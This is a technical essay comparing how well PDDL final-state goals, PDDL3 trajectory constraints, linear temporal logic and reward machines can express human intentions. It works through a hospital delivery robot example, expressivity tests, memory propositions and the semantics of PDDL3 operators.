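# Which human intentions can goal languages express? PDDL, temporal logic and reward machines compared

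## What it means for a goal language to express an intention

A goal language is a formal notation for writing down an agent's objective. Two branches of artificial intelligence, automated planning and reinforcement learning, depend on such notations. In automated planning, a program receives a model of the world and a goal, then searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually starts without a model. It tries actions, collects numerical rewards, and gradually learns to maximize their total. In both cases, somebody has to translate an intention, which people mostly hold in ordinary words, into symbols, and the notation limits how much of the intention they can express.

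Four notations cover much of the range of goal languages: final-state goals in the planning language PDDL, the constraints and preferences added by its extension PDDL3, linear temporal logic, and reward machines. Comparing them requires a set of intentions to test and a clear criterion for whether a notation expresses each one.

### A robot in a hospital

A delivery robot works on one floor of a hospital. The floor has a pharmacy, a corridor, wards A and B, an isolation ward, a charger and a vaccine fridge. The isolation ward lies between the pharmacy and ward A, so there is a tempting route straight through it. The staff have seven instructions for the robot:

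1. Bring the medicine to ward A.
2. Never enter the isolation ward.
3. Keep the vaccine fridge cold.
4. Keep coming back to both wards.
5. Serve both wards equally.
6. Be quick, but never at the cost of safety.
7. Always stay able to get back to the charger.

A *state* describes the floor at one moment: where the robot and the medicine are, and how warm the fridge is. A *proposition* is a basic statement that is true or false in each state. We start with seven. `at_A`, `at_B`, `at_iso` and `at_charger` give the robot's position, `holding` means "the robot is carrying the medicine", `med_A` means "the medicine is in ward A", and `cold` means "the fridge is cold enough". Planning languages often identify a state with the set of propositions true in it. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under constraints, does this.

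An *action* changes the state; for example, picking up the medicine makes `holding` true. A *plan* is a finite sequence of actions, such as "pick up the medicine, drive to the corridor, drive to ward A, put the medicine down". The *trace* of a run is the sequence of states it passes through, or of the propositions true in them. In the trace of this plan, leaving out the fridge, no proposition is true in the first state, `holding` is true in the second and third, `holding` and `at_A` are true in the fourth, and `at_A` and `med_A` are true in the fifth. This trace is finite, but a robot that patrols both wards with no closing time produces an infinite one.

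A plan is enough when every action has a predictable result. When actions can go wrong, the usual model is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. For example, driving down the corridor might succeed 90% of the time, and the other 10% of the time a swinging door pushes the robot into the isolation ward. The agent then needs a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action based on the current state or the history so far. The policy "if holding the medicine, drive towards ward A" needs only the state, but "go to whichever ward you did not visit last" needs the history, unless the state records the last visit.

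A *finite automaton* is a machine with finitely many memory states that reads a trace step by step and accepts or rejects it. For example, a machine with the three memory states "waiting", "done" and "failed" can check whether the medicine arrives before the robot has ever been in the isolation ward. It starts in "waiting", moves to "done" if `med_A` becomes true first or to "failed" if `at_iso` does, and then stays there. It accepts the traces that leave it in "done". A set of finite traces is a *regular language* if some finite automaton accepts exactly the traces in the set, so these traces form a regular language. The set of finite traces with equally many visits to both wards is not regular, because the difference between the two counts can grow beyond what a fixed number of memory states can record. For infinite traces, the counterpart of "regular" is "omega-regular".

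### The four languages

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) dates from 1998. It splits a planning task into a domain, which defines the types of object and the rules for actions, and a problem, which lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In the classical form that *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) describes, the goal is a condition on the state at the end of a valid plan, so it is called a final-state goal. Instruction 1 becomes the single proposition `med_A`.

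PDDL3 was the language of the fifth International Planning Competition, in 2006. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) introduces it for problems with very many solutions, or with goals that no plan can achieve together, where some plans are better than others. PDDL3 adds trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through, and preferences, which a valid plan may leave unmet. As a trajectory constraint, instruction 2 becomes `(always (not (at_iso)))`.

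Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas from propositions, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and operators for time: G ("always"), F ("eventually"), X ("in the next state") and U ("until"). LTL formulas apply to infinite traces, and LTLf, a variant with the same syntax, applies to finite ones. In LTL, instruction 4 becomes GF `at_A` ∧ GF `at_B`, which means that at every moment another visit to ward A and another visit to ward B are still to come.

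A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs numerical rewards as it reads the trace. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an office robot. The machine stays in one memory state until the robot picks up coffee, then moves to another and gives a reward of 1 when the coffee reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration on the way, the run ends with no reward. Replacing the coffee with medicine and the decorations with the isolation ward covers instructions 1 and 2 together. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contrasts LTL formulas, which describe what should happen, with reward machines, which specify a procedure for rewarding the agent.

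### Two tests of expression

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can communicate it to a learning agent, Bob, only through a reward signal. The paper separates what the task is for Alice from which signal conveys it to Bob. This separation is useful for any goal language, because one cannot check whether a formula captures a task before deciding what a task is. Two definitions of a task matter here, and each leads to a test of whether a formula captures the task.

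Suppose first that the task divides traces into good and bad. In principle, one could show a nurse every possible trace and ask whether it is good. A formula passes the *trace test* if it accepts exactly the traces that the nurse calls good. The goal `med_A` passes for a nurse who cares only about delivery, but it fails for one who also objects to the route through the isolation ward, because it accepts some traces that this nurse rejects.

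Suppose instead that the task is an ordering of policies from best to worst. A formula passes the *ranking test* if it puts the policies in the same order as the nurse would. If outcomes are partly random, one policy can produce many traces, so ranking policies by a formula requires a single value for each policy. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard value, which is the probability that the policy produces a trace the formula accepts. For a reward machine, the value is the policy's expected total reward, usually discounted by multiplying a reward t steps away by gamma to the power t, where gamma is below 1.

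A weaker version of the ranking test requires only that the formula and the person agree on the best policy. To see how much weaker it is, suppose a robot works in a hospital where nothing goes wrong by chance and can follow one of three policies: carry the medicine down the corridor to ward A, stay on its charger for good, or drive into the isolation ward and park there. The formula is ¬`at_iso` U `med_A`, "no isolation ward until the medicine is in ward A".

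| Policy | The nurse's ranking | Value under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver by the corridor | best | 1 |
| Stay on the charger | useless but harmless | 0 |
| Park in the isolation ward | worst | 0 |

The formula picks out the right best policy, and it also passes the trace test if the nurse would reject both of the other traces. But it fails the ranking test because it ranks a useless robot equal to a dangerous one. No other LTL formula would pass, because each policy produces exactly one trace and a formula is either true or false of a trace, so at least two of the three policies must tie. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, state the general limit that LTL cannot strictly order any three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. A reward of 1 for delivery and −1 for entering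 the isolation ward orders all three correctly.

The difference is harmless as long as the robot finds the best policy. If it does not, because builders have closed the corridor or training ended too early, the robot has to choose among policies that all have value 0, and its objective does not favour the charger over the isolation ward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue for rankings because a globally optimal policy is typically not feasible to find in a realistic robotics problem, so the objective has to rank correctly the mediocre policies that training produces. They also point out that the best-policy test rules out very little. Any policy that picks one fixed action in each state is optimal under some reward, such as one that gives 1 only when the agent takes the action that the policy prescribes.

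The ranking test can be too strict, though. Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. No reward can distinguish them, and it is hard to see why this matters. People may also lack a complete ranking, so Abel and colleagues use partial orders, which leave some pairs of policies uncompared. Still, not all failures are oddities of this kind. The same team drew 200 random sets of "acceptable" policies for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. For each set, they checked whether some Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed.

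Which goal language counts as more expressive can depend on the test. Judging by traces, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* ranks reward machines below LTL on the ground that they match regular expressions and cannot express conditions on an infinite sequence. Subramani and colleagues instead compare 17 formalisms by the policy rankings they can produce, and find that LTL and reward machines can each express something the other cannot. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) reverses the first ranking for finite traces, treating reward machines as subsuming LTLf.

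### One hospital or every hospital

Neither test specifies which environments the formula has to work in. It might only have to be correct on one floor with a known layout and door mechanisms, or the same formula might have to stay correct when the floor or the doors change. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) argues for the stricter requirement by comparing goals to computer programs. The environment is the input, the policy is the output, and the same program should ideally work on every input.

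They support this with a small example, which can be adapted to the hospital. The robot at the pharmacy has two routes to ward A. The shortcut spends one step in the isolation ward and then always reaches ward A. The corridor normally takes the same number of steps, but with probability p the swinging door pushes the robot into the isolation ward, where it gets stuck permanently. The staff want the best chance of reaching ward A without entering the isolation ward. The shortcut never achieves this and the corridor does so with probability 1 − p, so the corridor is the right choice for every p below 1.

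Now try to get this behaviour from rewards. Pay 1 for reaching ward A, charge a penalty r for every step in the isolation ward, and set gamma to 0.8. The two routes are then worth:

- shortcut: 0.8 − r
- corridor: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

The 5 is the discounted number of penalties the robot receives if it stays stuck forever, 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on. The corridor scores higher than the shortcut when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. If the door malfunctions one time in ten, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. If it malfunctions three times in ten, the left-hand side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. Raising the penalty then makes the corridor score even worse relative to the shortcut, because the robot is penalised once on the shortcut but endlessly if the door traps it. The formula ¬`at_iso` U `at_A` needs no adjustment, because it gives the shortcut 0 and the corridor 1 − p for any value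 of p.

The reward counts visits to bad states, but the staff care only whether there has been one. Littman and colleagues fix this by adding one bit of memory that records whether the robot has already been in a bad state. The reward can then go only to deliveries made without entering a bad state, which makes the corridor the best choice again for every p below 1. Adding memory does not always work, however. Alur and colleagues require that a translation from formulas to rewards give the correct optimal policy for all transition probabilities, since a learning agent does not know them in advance. They prove that no discounted reward machine can do this in general, even when the goal is just to reach some place eventually.

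Abel and colleagues have a similar result for Markov rewards. For a single known environment, an efficient algorithm either constructs a reward that captures the task or establishes that none exists, and this extends to any finite list of environments. However, some tasks can be captured by a reward in each environment on a list but not by the same reward in all of them. Instruction 7 is such a task. Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent that must always be *able* to return to its start state. They call a reward "contingently equivalent" to such a task if it gives the right ranking in one environment, and "robustly equivalent" if it does so in all environments. An engineer with a floor plan can list the places from which the charger is out of reach and attach a penalty to each, but that list is wrong for another building.

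The list may be enough for a robot that never leaves one well-mapped floor, but a learning agent is meant to cope with surroundings that nobody has described to it. "Expressible in every environment" can mean strictly that one specification works everywhere, or more loosely that each environment has some specification that works there, and the two are easy to confuse. Subramani and colleagues allow a new specification for each environment, so a positive result in their comparison does not mean that one formula works everywhere.

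### Every verdict depends on the vocabulary

The same formula can be used in different hospitals only because it refers to propositions rather than particular states. Alur and colleagues call such objectives abstract specifications. They can be interpreted in any MDP that has a *labelling function*, which determines which propositions are true in a given state. For example, `at_A` can stand for a room on the second floor in one building and on the fifth in another.

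What a goal language can express therefore depends a good deal on the choice of propositions. If the robot's sensors reported only whether the fridge's compressor was running, none of the four languages could state instruction 3 properly, but with the proposition `cold` it is a few symbols long. Abel and colleagues give a clearer example, the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If the state records only the agent's coordinates, no Markov reward makes the four policies that obey better than all the others. Once the state also records the previous move, rewarding the agent for repeating it is enough.

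Adding a suitable proposition also makes the harder instructions expressible. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that reward machines cannot express rewards that depend on how many times the agent has reached a state, as instruction 5 requires. But with a proposition `tally_even`, true whenever the robot has visited both wards equally often, even a final-state goal can require equal service at the end of the day. Similarly, with a proposition `can_return`, true wherever a route to the charger exists, instruction 7 becomes G `can_return`.

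Something still has to compute these propositions. The labelling function looks only at the latest step, so the state has to include a counter to keep the tally. `can_return` has to be computed from a map, separately for each building. In the extreme case, a proposition `staff_satisfied` would let every language express every intention, and the comparison would be worthless. A claim that a language can or cannot express something therefore means little until the propositions are fixed, and choosing them is already part of specifying the intention. The four languages differ a great deal when they are limited to the seven propositions listed at the start and no counters or route-finders are used to compute them.

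## Goals about the final state in classical PDDL

Classical PDDL covers problems in which every action has a predictable result, and its goals can only state what must be true in the final state. This is enough for instruction 1, and a modeller can express a good deal more by changing the description of the world along with the goal.

### A planning problem in PDDL

Besides types and actions, a PDDL domain declares *predicates*, which are propositions with gaps for objects. Putting ward A into the gap of `(robot_at ?p)` gives `(robot_at ward_a)`, which is the proposition `at_A` under another name. Without the fridge, a domain for the delivery robot could look like this:

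```
(define (domain hospital)
  (:requirements :strips :typing)
  (:types place item)
  (:predicates (robot_at ?p - place) (path ?p ?q - place)
               (item_at ?i - item ?p - place) (holding ?i - item))
  (:action drive
    :parameters (?from ?to - place)
    :precondition (and (robot_at ?from) (path ?from ?to))
    :effect (and (not (robot_at ?from)) (robot_at ?to)))
  (:action pick_up
    :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
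    :precondition (and (robot_at ?p) (item_at ?i ?p))
    :effect (and (holding ?i) (not (item_at ?i ?p))))
  (:action put_down
    :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
    :precondition (and (robot_at ?p) (holding ?i))
    :effect (and (item_at ?i ?p) (not (holding ?i)))))
```

An action's preconditions must hold before the robot can take it. Its effects list the propositions that the action makes true and, after `not`, those that it makes false. All other propositions stay the same. If add(a) and del(a) are these two lists for an action a, then taking a in state s leads to the state (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a).

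The matching problem file is:

```
(define (problem morning_round)
  (:domain hospital)
  (:objects pharmacy corridor ward_a ward_b iso charger - place
            medicine - item)
  (:init (robot_at pharmacy) (item_at medicine pharmacy)
         (path pharmacy corridor) (path corridor ward_a)
         (path corridor ward_b) (path corridor charger)
         (path pharmacy iso) (path iso ward_a))
         ; plus the same six paths in reverse
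  (:goal (item_at medicine ward_a)))
```

Any proposition missing from `:init` is false at the start. The last line expresses instruction 1. A file's `:requirements` line lists the PDDL features it uses, and *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, a guide from Linköping University, lists `:adl` as the one that allows "or" and quantifiers in goals. With `:adl`, the goal `(exists (?i - item) (item_at ?i ward_a))` is satisfied when any item is in ward A.

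A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the robot takes that action and the final state satisfies the goal. "Pick up the medicine, drive to the corridor, drive to ward A, put the medicine down" is valid. The same plan with the isolation ward in place of the corridor is also valid. Both plans end in the same state and have four actions, so neither the goal nor plan length distinguishes them. Gerevini and Long point out that before PDDL3, length was the only measure of plan quality for problems without numbers.

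### Why avoidance, order and "only once" fail

The tie between the two routes follows from a general argument. Suppose two traces end in the same state, but the nurse accepts only one. A final-state goal depends only on that state, so either both traces satisfy it or neither does, and it fails the trace test in both cases. One such pair therefore proves that no final-state goal can express the intention.

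| Intention | Acceptable run | Unacceptable run |
|---|---|---|
| Never enter the isolation ward | pharmacy, corridor, ward A | pharmacy, isolation ward, ward A |
| Visit ward B before ward A | pharmacy, corridor, ward B, corridor, ward A, corridor, charger | pharmacy, corridor, ward A, corridor, ward B, corridor, charger |
| Visit ward A only once | pharmacy, corridor, ward A, corridor, charger | pharmacy, corridor, ward A, corridor, ward A, corridor, charger |

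If the medicine and the fridge end up in the same state in both runs of a row, all seven propositions have the same final values. Adding "or", "not" or quantifiers to the goal can't distinguish the two runs, because they only combine facts about that final state. A goal over these propositions can't even express "visit both wards". The obvious attempt, `(and (robot_at ward_a) (robot_at ward_b))`, requires the robot to be in two places at once.

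*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) describes the classic planning goal as reachability, written in LTL as F `target`, "eventually the target". This closely matches a final-state goal, but F `med_A` is also true of a run in which the robot delivers the medicine and then takes it away, and that run does not satisfy the final-state goal. A planner can ignore the difference when it searches for a plan, because the plan can always end at delivery.

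The original 1998 version of PDDL was broader and included a feature for safety constraints. According to *PDDL papers*, a page from ICAPS, the conference that hosts the planning competition, the subset for the 2000 competition left out many unused features, including safety constraints.

### Adding memory to the state

There is an obvious reply to the proof. If the last state carries no record of the journey, the modeller can put one there.

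For instruction 2, one bit of memory is enough, as it was for the reward in the example of the two routes. Here the bit is a proposition `has_entered_iso` that starts false. Driving into the isolation ward makes it true, and no action makes it false again. The modeller declares the new predicates, adds `(isolation iso)` to `:init`, and rewrites the driving action and the goal:

```
(:action drive
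  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (robot_at ?from) (path ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (robot_at ?from)) (robot_at ?to)
               (when (isolation ?to) (has_entered_iso))))

(:goal (and (item_at medicine ward_a) (not (has_entered_iso))))
```

The `when` clause is a *conditional effect*, which happens only if its condition holds when the action is taken. After the corridor plan, `has_entered_iso` is still false and the goal holds. The plan through the isolation ward makes `has_entered_iso` true, so that plan is no longer valid. The two runs in the first row of the table now end in different states, so the proof no longer applies to them.

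The same method works for the other rows. For "ward B before ward A", the robot sets `visited_B` when it enters ward B, and sets `wrong_order` if it enters ward A while `visited_B` is false. For "only once", entering ward A sets `visited_A`, and also sets `revisited_A` if `visited_A` was already true. The goal then requires `visited_A` to be true and `revisited_A` to be false. A goal can also require an even number of visits by using a proposition that flips at each visit.

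In *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2016) treat each valid plan as a word whose letters are actions, and ask which sets of words a planning problem can have as its solutions. They show that, with conditional effects, these sets are exactly the regular languages. To encode an automaton, they add one proposition for each of its states and give every action conditional effects that copy the automaton's moves. The goal is a single further proposition that is true whenever the automaton is in an accepting state. Conversely, a planning problem with n propositions has at most 2ⁿ states, so it is already a finite automaton. Such a problem therefore cannot express equal service to both wards over plans of any length, because that set of plans is not regular.

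This result requires conditional effects. Without them, taking an action twice in a row leads to the same state as taking it once, because the first time already makes everything it adds true and everything it deletes false, except what it also adds. Höller and colleagues show that a goal therefore cannot require the robot to perform an action exactly three times and do nothing else. A modeller could split the action into three copies with different names, but their comparison does not allow changes to the set of actions.

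### What the memory costs

The goal in the new problem is still one short line, but most of instruction 2 is now encoded in the driving action. Normally one domain serves many jobs, each with its own problem file. With memory propositions, each new intention about the journey also requires editing the domain. Every action that could matter has to update the record, including actions added later. If someone adds an action that lets the robot follow a nurse through a door and forgets to update `has_entered_iso`, the planner will accept plans that break the rule. The goal also can't be reused at another hospital on its own, because it is meaningless in a domain that does not keep the record.

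One drawback of translating from one planning language to another is that the domain can grow, and *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2011) proves theorems about this growth. A translation may add auxiliary propositions, set their initial values and include them in the goal, but the new domain may be only polynomially larger than the old one. It must also translate the actions without looking at the initial state and goal. Otherwise it could solve the problem itself and output a trivial one with the same answer, and all planning languages would count as equally expressive.

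Nebel proves that, under these rules, some features can be translated away while making plans longer by at most a fixed number of steps. For example, the basic subset of PDDL, called STRIPS, has no `not` in goals, but a goal can instead require a proposition `iso_unvisited` that starts true and becomes false on entry. No translation can remove conditional effects in general if plans may grow only linearly, though one exists if plans may grow polynomially. This difference is not visible from computational complexity alone, because deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory) with or without conditional effects.

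A compiler can do this rewriting automatically, turning the user's temporal formula into extra propositions and a final-state goal. Behnke and Biundo report in *X and more Parallelism* that, for LTL goals, the compiler must either add new actions or use a construction that is exponential in the size of the formula. But when the formula refers only to the past, Fuggitti (2023) encodes the goal into standard final-state planning with minimal overhead. The proposition `has_entered_iso` shows why. "The robot has been in the isolation ward" is true now if it was true one step ago or if the robot is there now, so one remembered truth value is enough, however long the plan is.

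In *On the Expressive Power of Planning Formalisms in Conjunction with LTL*, Lin and Bercher (2022) study what a planning language can express when the temporal formula is kept. They again treat solution sets as formal languages and compare them with classes such as the star-free languages, a smaller family than the regular languages.

Compilers remove the tedious work and prevent forgotten updates. They also weaken the claim that classical PDDL expresses the intention, because people write the intention in another language and PDDL is only the output format.

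### What memory cannot reach

A record of the journey doesn't cover what happens after the plan ends. If the goal includes `cold`, the fridge must be cold when the robot stops, but it may be warm ten minutes later. Instruction 4 is a harder case, because a robot that keeps returning to both wards never reaches a final state.

Bauer and Haslum describe the usual convention in planning for treating a finite plan as an endless run, which is to assume that the last state repeats for ever. On this reading, a fridge that is cold at the end stays cold for ever, which is true only if nothing in the building changes after the robot stops. Instruction 4 becomes impossible to satisfy, because a robot that stays in one state is in at most one ward.

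Classical PDDL goals also cannot express that partial success is better than none. Suppose the robot has to take one medicine to ward A and another to ward B, and the door to ward B is locked. The goal is the conjunction of both deliveries, so it is false whether the robot delivers one medicine or never leaves the charger. A planner that must satisfy this goal reports that there is no plan. Extra propositions do not help, because the goal is still only true or false. It cannot distinguish all three outcomes (both medicines delivered, one or none), just as the LTL formula could not rank three policies.

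Fox and Long's *PDDL2.1* (2003) added numbers and objective functions, so a user can ask, for instance, for the plan that uses the least energy. The objective ranks only the plans that reach the goal. To rank partial failures as well, a modeller can add an artificial action, "give up on ward B", which satisfies that part of the goal but carries a large penalty. The penalties then determine the ranking, and the goal itself remains a yes-or-no condition.

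### Reaching a goal when actions can fail

When an action can have several results, "reach the goal" can mean different things. *Weak, Strong, and Strong Cyclic Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (Cimatti, Pistore and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes three meanings, and the solution in each case is a policy.

A *strong* solution reaches the goal whatever the outcomes of its actions. Suppose the swinging door can push the robot from the corridor into the isolation ward, but the robot can drive on from there to ward A. Then a policy of driving on to ward A from wherever the robot ends up is a strong solution for instruction 1.

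A *strong cyclic* solution reaches the goal if the robot keeps trying. If the medicine can slip out of the gripper, no policy can guarantee delivery within a fixed number of steps, but "try to pick it up until it works" always leaves success possible and ends only in success. Pistore and Vardi (2011), in *The Planning Spectrum*, note that such a policy runs forever only if the same action fails every time, and that people usually accept this exception. If each attempt independently works nine times in ten, the chance of ten failures in a row is one in ten billion. The guarantee assumes that another attempt has a real chance of working, which is false if the gripper's motor is broken.

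A *weak* solution can succeed but is not guaranteed to. With the swinging door, the corridor route is only a weak solution for instructions 1 and 2 together, because the door may push the robot into the isolation ward. If that happens, `has_entered_iso` stays true permanently, so the robot cannot recover by trying again.

These three are the only possibilities for reachability goals on a scale that Pistore and Vardi construct. They imagine a hostile and a friendly player who take turns choosing the outcomes of actions. For temporal goals in general, the different orders of play produce eight degrees of success. For reachability, these reduce to three because the friendly player needs only one turn to reach the goal, if it is reachable, and nothing later can undo reaching it. The PDDL goal `(item_at medicine ward_a)` is the same in all three cases, so whoever sets the task has to specify separately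 which degree they want.

Staff will often want different degrees for different instructions. For example, the robot may deliver the medicine by trial and error if necessary, but it must stay out of the isolation ward under every outcome. Pistore and Vardi consider it the main weakness of their logic, compared with richer ones, that it cannot combine degrees in this way. For this pair of instructions, the memory proposition solves the problem. The staff can set a goal that requires both delivery and `(not (has_entered_iso))`, and ask for a strong cyclic solution. If some outcome could bring the robot into the isolation ward before delivery, the goal would be unreachable from then on, so the policy would not be strong cyclic. Every solution may therefore retry the gripper as often as it needs to, but must keep the robot out of the isolation ward until the medicine has arrived.

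## Avoidance, order and deadlines in PDDL3

In classical PDDL, a modeller who cares about the robot's route has to make the actions record it. In PDDL3, the goal can refer to the route directly, so the driving action can stay as it is.

### Why the language grew

Earlier planning competitions had judged planners largely by how fast they produced a plan. For the 2006 competition, Gerevini and Long wanted to give more weight to plan quality, which required a notation for what makes one plan better than another. Some of their examples concern what happens during the plan more than its final state. For instance, a fragile block must never have anything on top of it, and no truck should visit the same place more than once. They also saw that constraints could serve as hints to the planner. If a user knows that every optimal plan has some property, stating it as a constraint keeps the planner from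 wasting time on plans without it.

Besides preferences, PDDL3 has hard constraints, which every valid plan must satisfy. These are enough for avoidance, order and deadlines.

The user writes constraints in a field called `:constraints`, in either the problem file or the domain file. Gerevini and Long intend the domain file for rules that are not physical limits but still apply to every job, such as legal requirements and operating procedures. Instruction 2 is a rule of this kind, and with the predicate `isolation` from the earlier memory example it becomes:

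```
(:constraints
  (always (forall (?p - place)
    (implies (isolation ?p) (not (robot_at ?p))))))
```

This works in any hospital whose problem file marks the isolation wards. It also covers actions added later, such as following a nurse through a door, as long as their effects update the robot's position correctly.

### Ten operators on a finite trace

A plan produces a timed trace (S0, 0), (S1, t1), …, (Sn, tn). S0 is the initial state, and each later state results from a *happening*, which is the set of all effects that occur at one moment. PDDL3 evaluates the goal on the whole trace, not just on Sn. In the table, φ and ψ are conditions on a single state.

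| Operator | Holds on a trace when | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| `(at end φ)` | φ is true in Sn | The medicine is in ward A when the plan stops |
| `(always φ)` | φ is true in every state from S0 to Sn | The robot is never in the isolation ward |
| `(sometime φ)` | φ is true in at least one state | The robot calls at ward B |
| `(within t φ)` | φ is true in some state Si with ti ≤ t | The medicine reaches ward A by time 10 |
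| `(at-most-once φ)` | the states where φ is true form at most one unbroken stretch | The robot makes at most one visit to ward A |
| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | for every Si where φ is true, ψ is true in Si or a later state | After ward A, the robot goes to the charger |
| `(sometime-before φ ψ)` | for every Si where φ is true, ψ is true in a strictly earlier state | The robot visits ward B before ward A |
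| `(always-within t φ ψ)` | for every Si where φ is true, ψ is true in Si or a later state, at most t time units after Si | With the medicine in hand, the robot is at most 5 steps from ward A |
| `(hold-during t1 t2 φ)` | φ is true from t1 until just before t2 | The robot stays on the charger from time 20 to time 30 |
| `(hold-after t φ)` | φ is true after t (the exact meaning is disputed, as explained below) | The robot is on the charger after time 22 |

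A goal with no operator counts as `at end`, so older problem files keep their meaning. In plans without durations, the numbers in operators count happenings, so `within 10` means "within ten actions" if the robot does one thing at a time.

These operators can express the route-dependent intentions that final-state goals could not. "Visit both wards" becomes `(and (sometime (robot_at ward_a)) (sometime (robot_at ward_b)))`. Each ward needs its own `sometime`, because `(sometime (and …))` would require the robot to be in both places in the same state. "Ward B before ward A" becomes `(sometime-before (robot_at ward_a) (robot_at ward_b))`. The arguments are easy to reverse by mistake, because ward A comes first in the formula although the robot visits it second. "Ward A only once" needs `at-most-once` to set the upper limit and `sometime` to require a visit. If the robot arrives in ward A and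 then puts the medicine down, it is there for two consecutive states, which count as one visit.

The operators with two conditions are weaker than they look. Marzal, Babli and colleagues (2017), in *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks*, point out that they apply only if φ occurs, and that one occurrence of ψ can serve several occurrences of φ. A robot that never leaves the pharmacy satisfies "ward B before ward A" because it never visits ward A. A robot that visits ward A three times and then charges once satisfies `(sometime-after (robot_at ward_a) (robot_at charger))`, so this constraint does not express "recharge after each visit".

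Deadlines have a similar gap. `(within 10 (item_at medicine ward_a))` holds if the robot delivers the medicine at time 8 and takes it away again at time 9. Adding the final-state goal does not fully close the gap, since the robot could bring the medicine back at time 50. The staff probably want `(hold-during 10 1000 (item_at medicine ward_a))`, where 1000 is later than any plan will end. Under Marzal and colleagues' definition, if the window runs past the end of the plan, φ must be true from t1 to the last state, and if the plan ends before the window opens, φ must be true in the last state.

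`hold-after` is best avoided because its definitions conflict. Gerevini and Long explain it as "φ must be true after time t", which seems to require φ in every state after t. The formal definition in Marzal and colleagues requires φ in only one such state, or in the last state if the plan is over by then. Gerevini and Long also give a recipe that uses a *timed initial literal*, a fact that changes at a set time whatever the robot does. A dummy fact d becomes true at time t, and the plan must satisfy `(sometime-after d φ)`. Because d is still true in the last state, φ must be true there too, and the recipe requires nothing more. Suppose t = 22 and φ means that the robot is on the charger. If the robot is on the charger at time 23 but ends its plan in the corridor at time 24, the one-state definition accepts this trace and the recipe rejects it.

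PDDL3 still cannot express instruction 4. The natural encoding requires a visit to ward B after every visit to ward A, and a visit to ward A after every visit to ward B. On a finite trace, no visit follows the last one, so only plans that visit neither ward satisfy both constraints.

### What "never" covers

A run *avoids* a condition φ if φ is false in every state of its trace, including the first and the last. In PDDL3 this is `(always (not φ))`. For instruction 2, φ is `(robot_at iso)`, and the two four-action plans for delivering the medicine now get different verdicts:

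| State | Plan through the corridor | Plan through the isolation ward |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | in the pharmacy | in the pharmacy |
| S1 | in the pharmacy, holding the medicine | in the pharmacy, holding the medicine |
| S2 | in the corridor, holding the medicine | in the isolation ward, holding the medicine |
| S3 | in ward A, holding the medicine | in ward A, holding the medicine |
| S4 | in ward A, medicine delivered | in ward A, medicine delivered |
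| Verdict | accepted | rejected because of S2 |

In this hospital, avoidance doesn't lengthen the robot's plan, because both routes have the same length. Elsewhere it can make a plan much longer. In an example from *LexiCon*, an agent has to reach a red ball in a building with several rooms. The shortest plan has 4 actions, but this rises to 14 when one particular door must always stay locked and two smaller constraints apply.

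The definition is exact, but there are cases in which it differs from what people mean by "never".

**The forbidden state is true at the start.** Suppose the night shift left the robot in the isolation ward. S0 then violates the constraint, so no plan can satisfy it. The staff would presumably be happy if the robot drove out and stayed out, because the instruction was never to *enter* the ward. The memory proposition `has_entered_iso` captures this reading because it records only entries. The two ways of writing instruction 2 therefore differ only when the robot starts inside. In PDDL3, `(at-most-once (robot_at iso))` together with a final state outside the ward gives the right result in that case. If the robot starts outside, however, the same formula permits one visit, so the user has to choose the formula based on the initial state.

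**The forbidden state lies between two recorded states.** The trace contains only the states that follow happenings. If the modeller describes the shortcut as a single action that takes the robot from the pharmacy to ward A, no state in the trace has the robot in the isolation ward, so the plan satisfies the constraint. Actions with a duration can cause the same problem. In the trucking domain that Marzal and colleagues use, driving deletes the old location when the trip starts and adds the new one when it ends. The truck has no location during the trip, so a constraint on locations doesn't cover the places it drives through. The modeller can fix this by adding effects that make `crossing_iso` true at the start of the shortcut and false at the end, and then forbidding `crossing_iso`.

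**The nurses forbid an action rather than a state.** Suppose the robot can open the door to ward A with its key card or by ramming it, and both actions have the same effect, `door_open`. The nurses forbid ramming. A plan that uses the card and one that rams the door pass through the same states, so no constraint on states can accept one and reject the other. Gerevini and Long acknowledge that propositions about which actions occur would be valuable, but PDDL3.0, the competition version, restricts constraints to states. We can again solve this by adding a memory proposition, `has_rammed`, which the ramming action makes true.

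In each of these cases, the operator `always` behaves as defined. The mismatch comes from the description of the world, so a user who reads only the constraint will not notice it.

### The operators that PDDL3.0 leaves out

The list of ten omits several features of temporal logic. Gerevini and Long left them out partly because they found that many interesting goals did not need them, and partly because competitors had limited time to adapt their planners.

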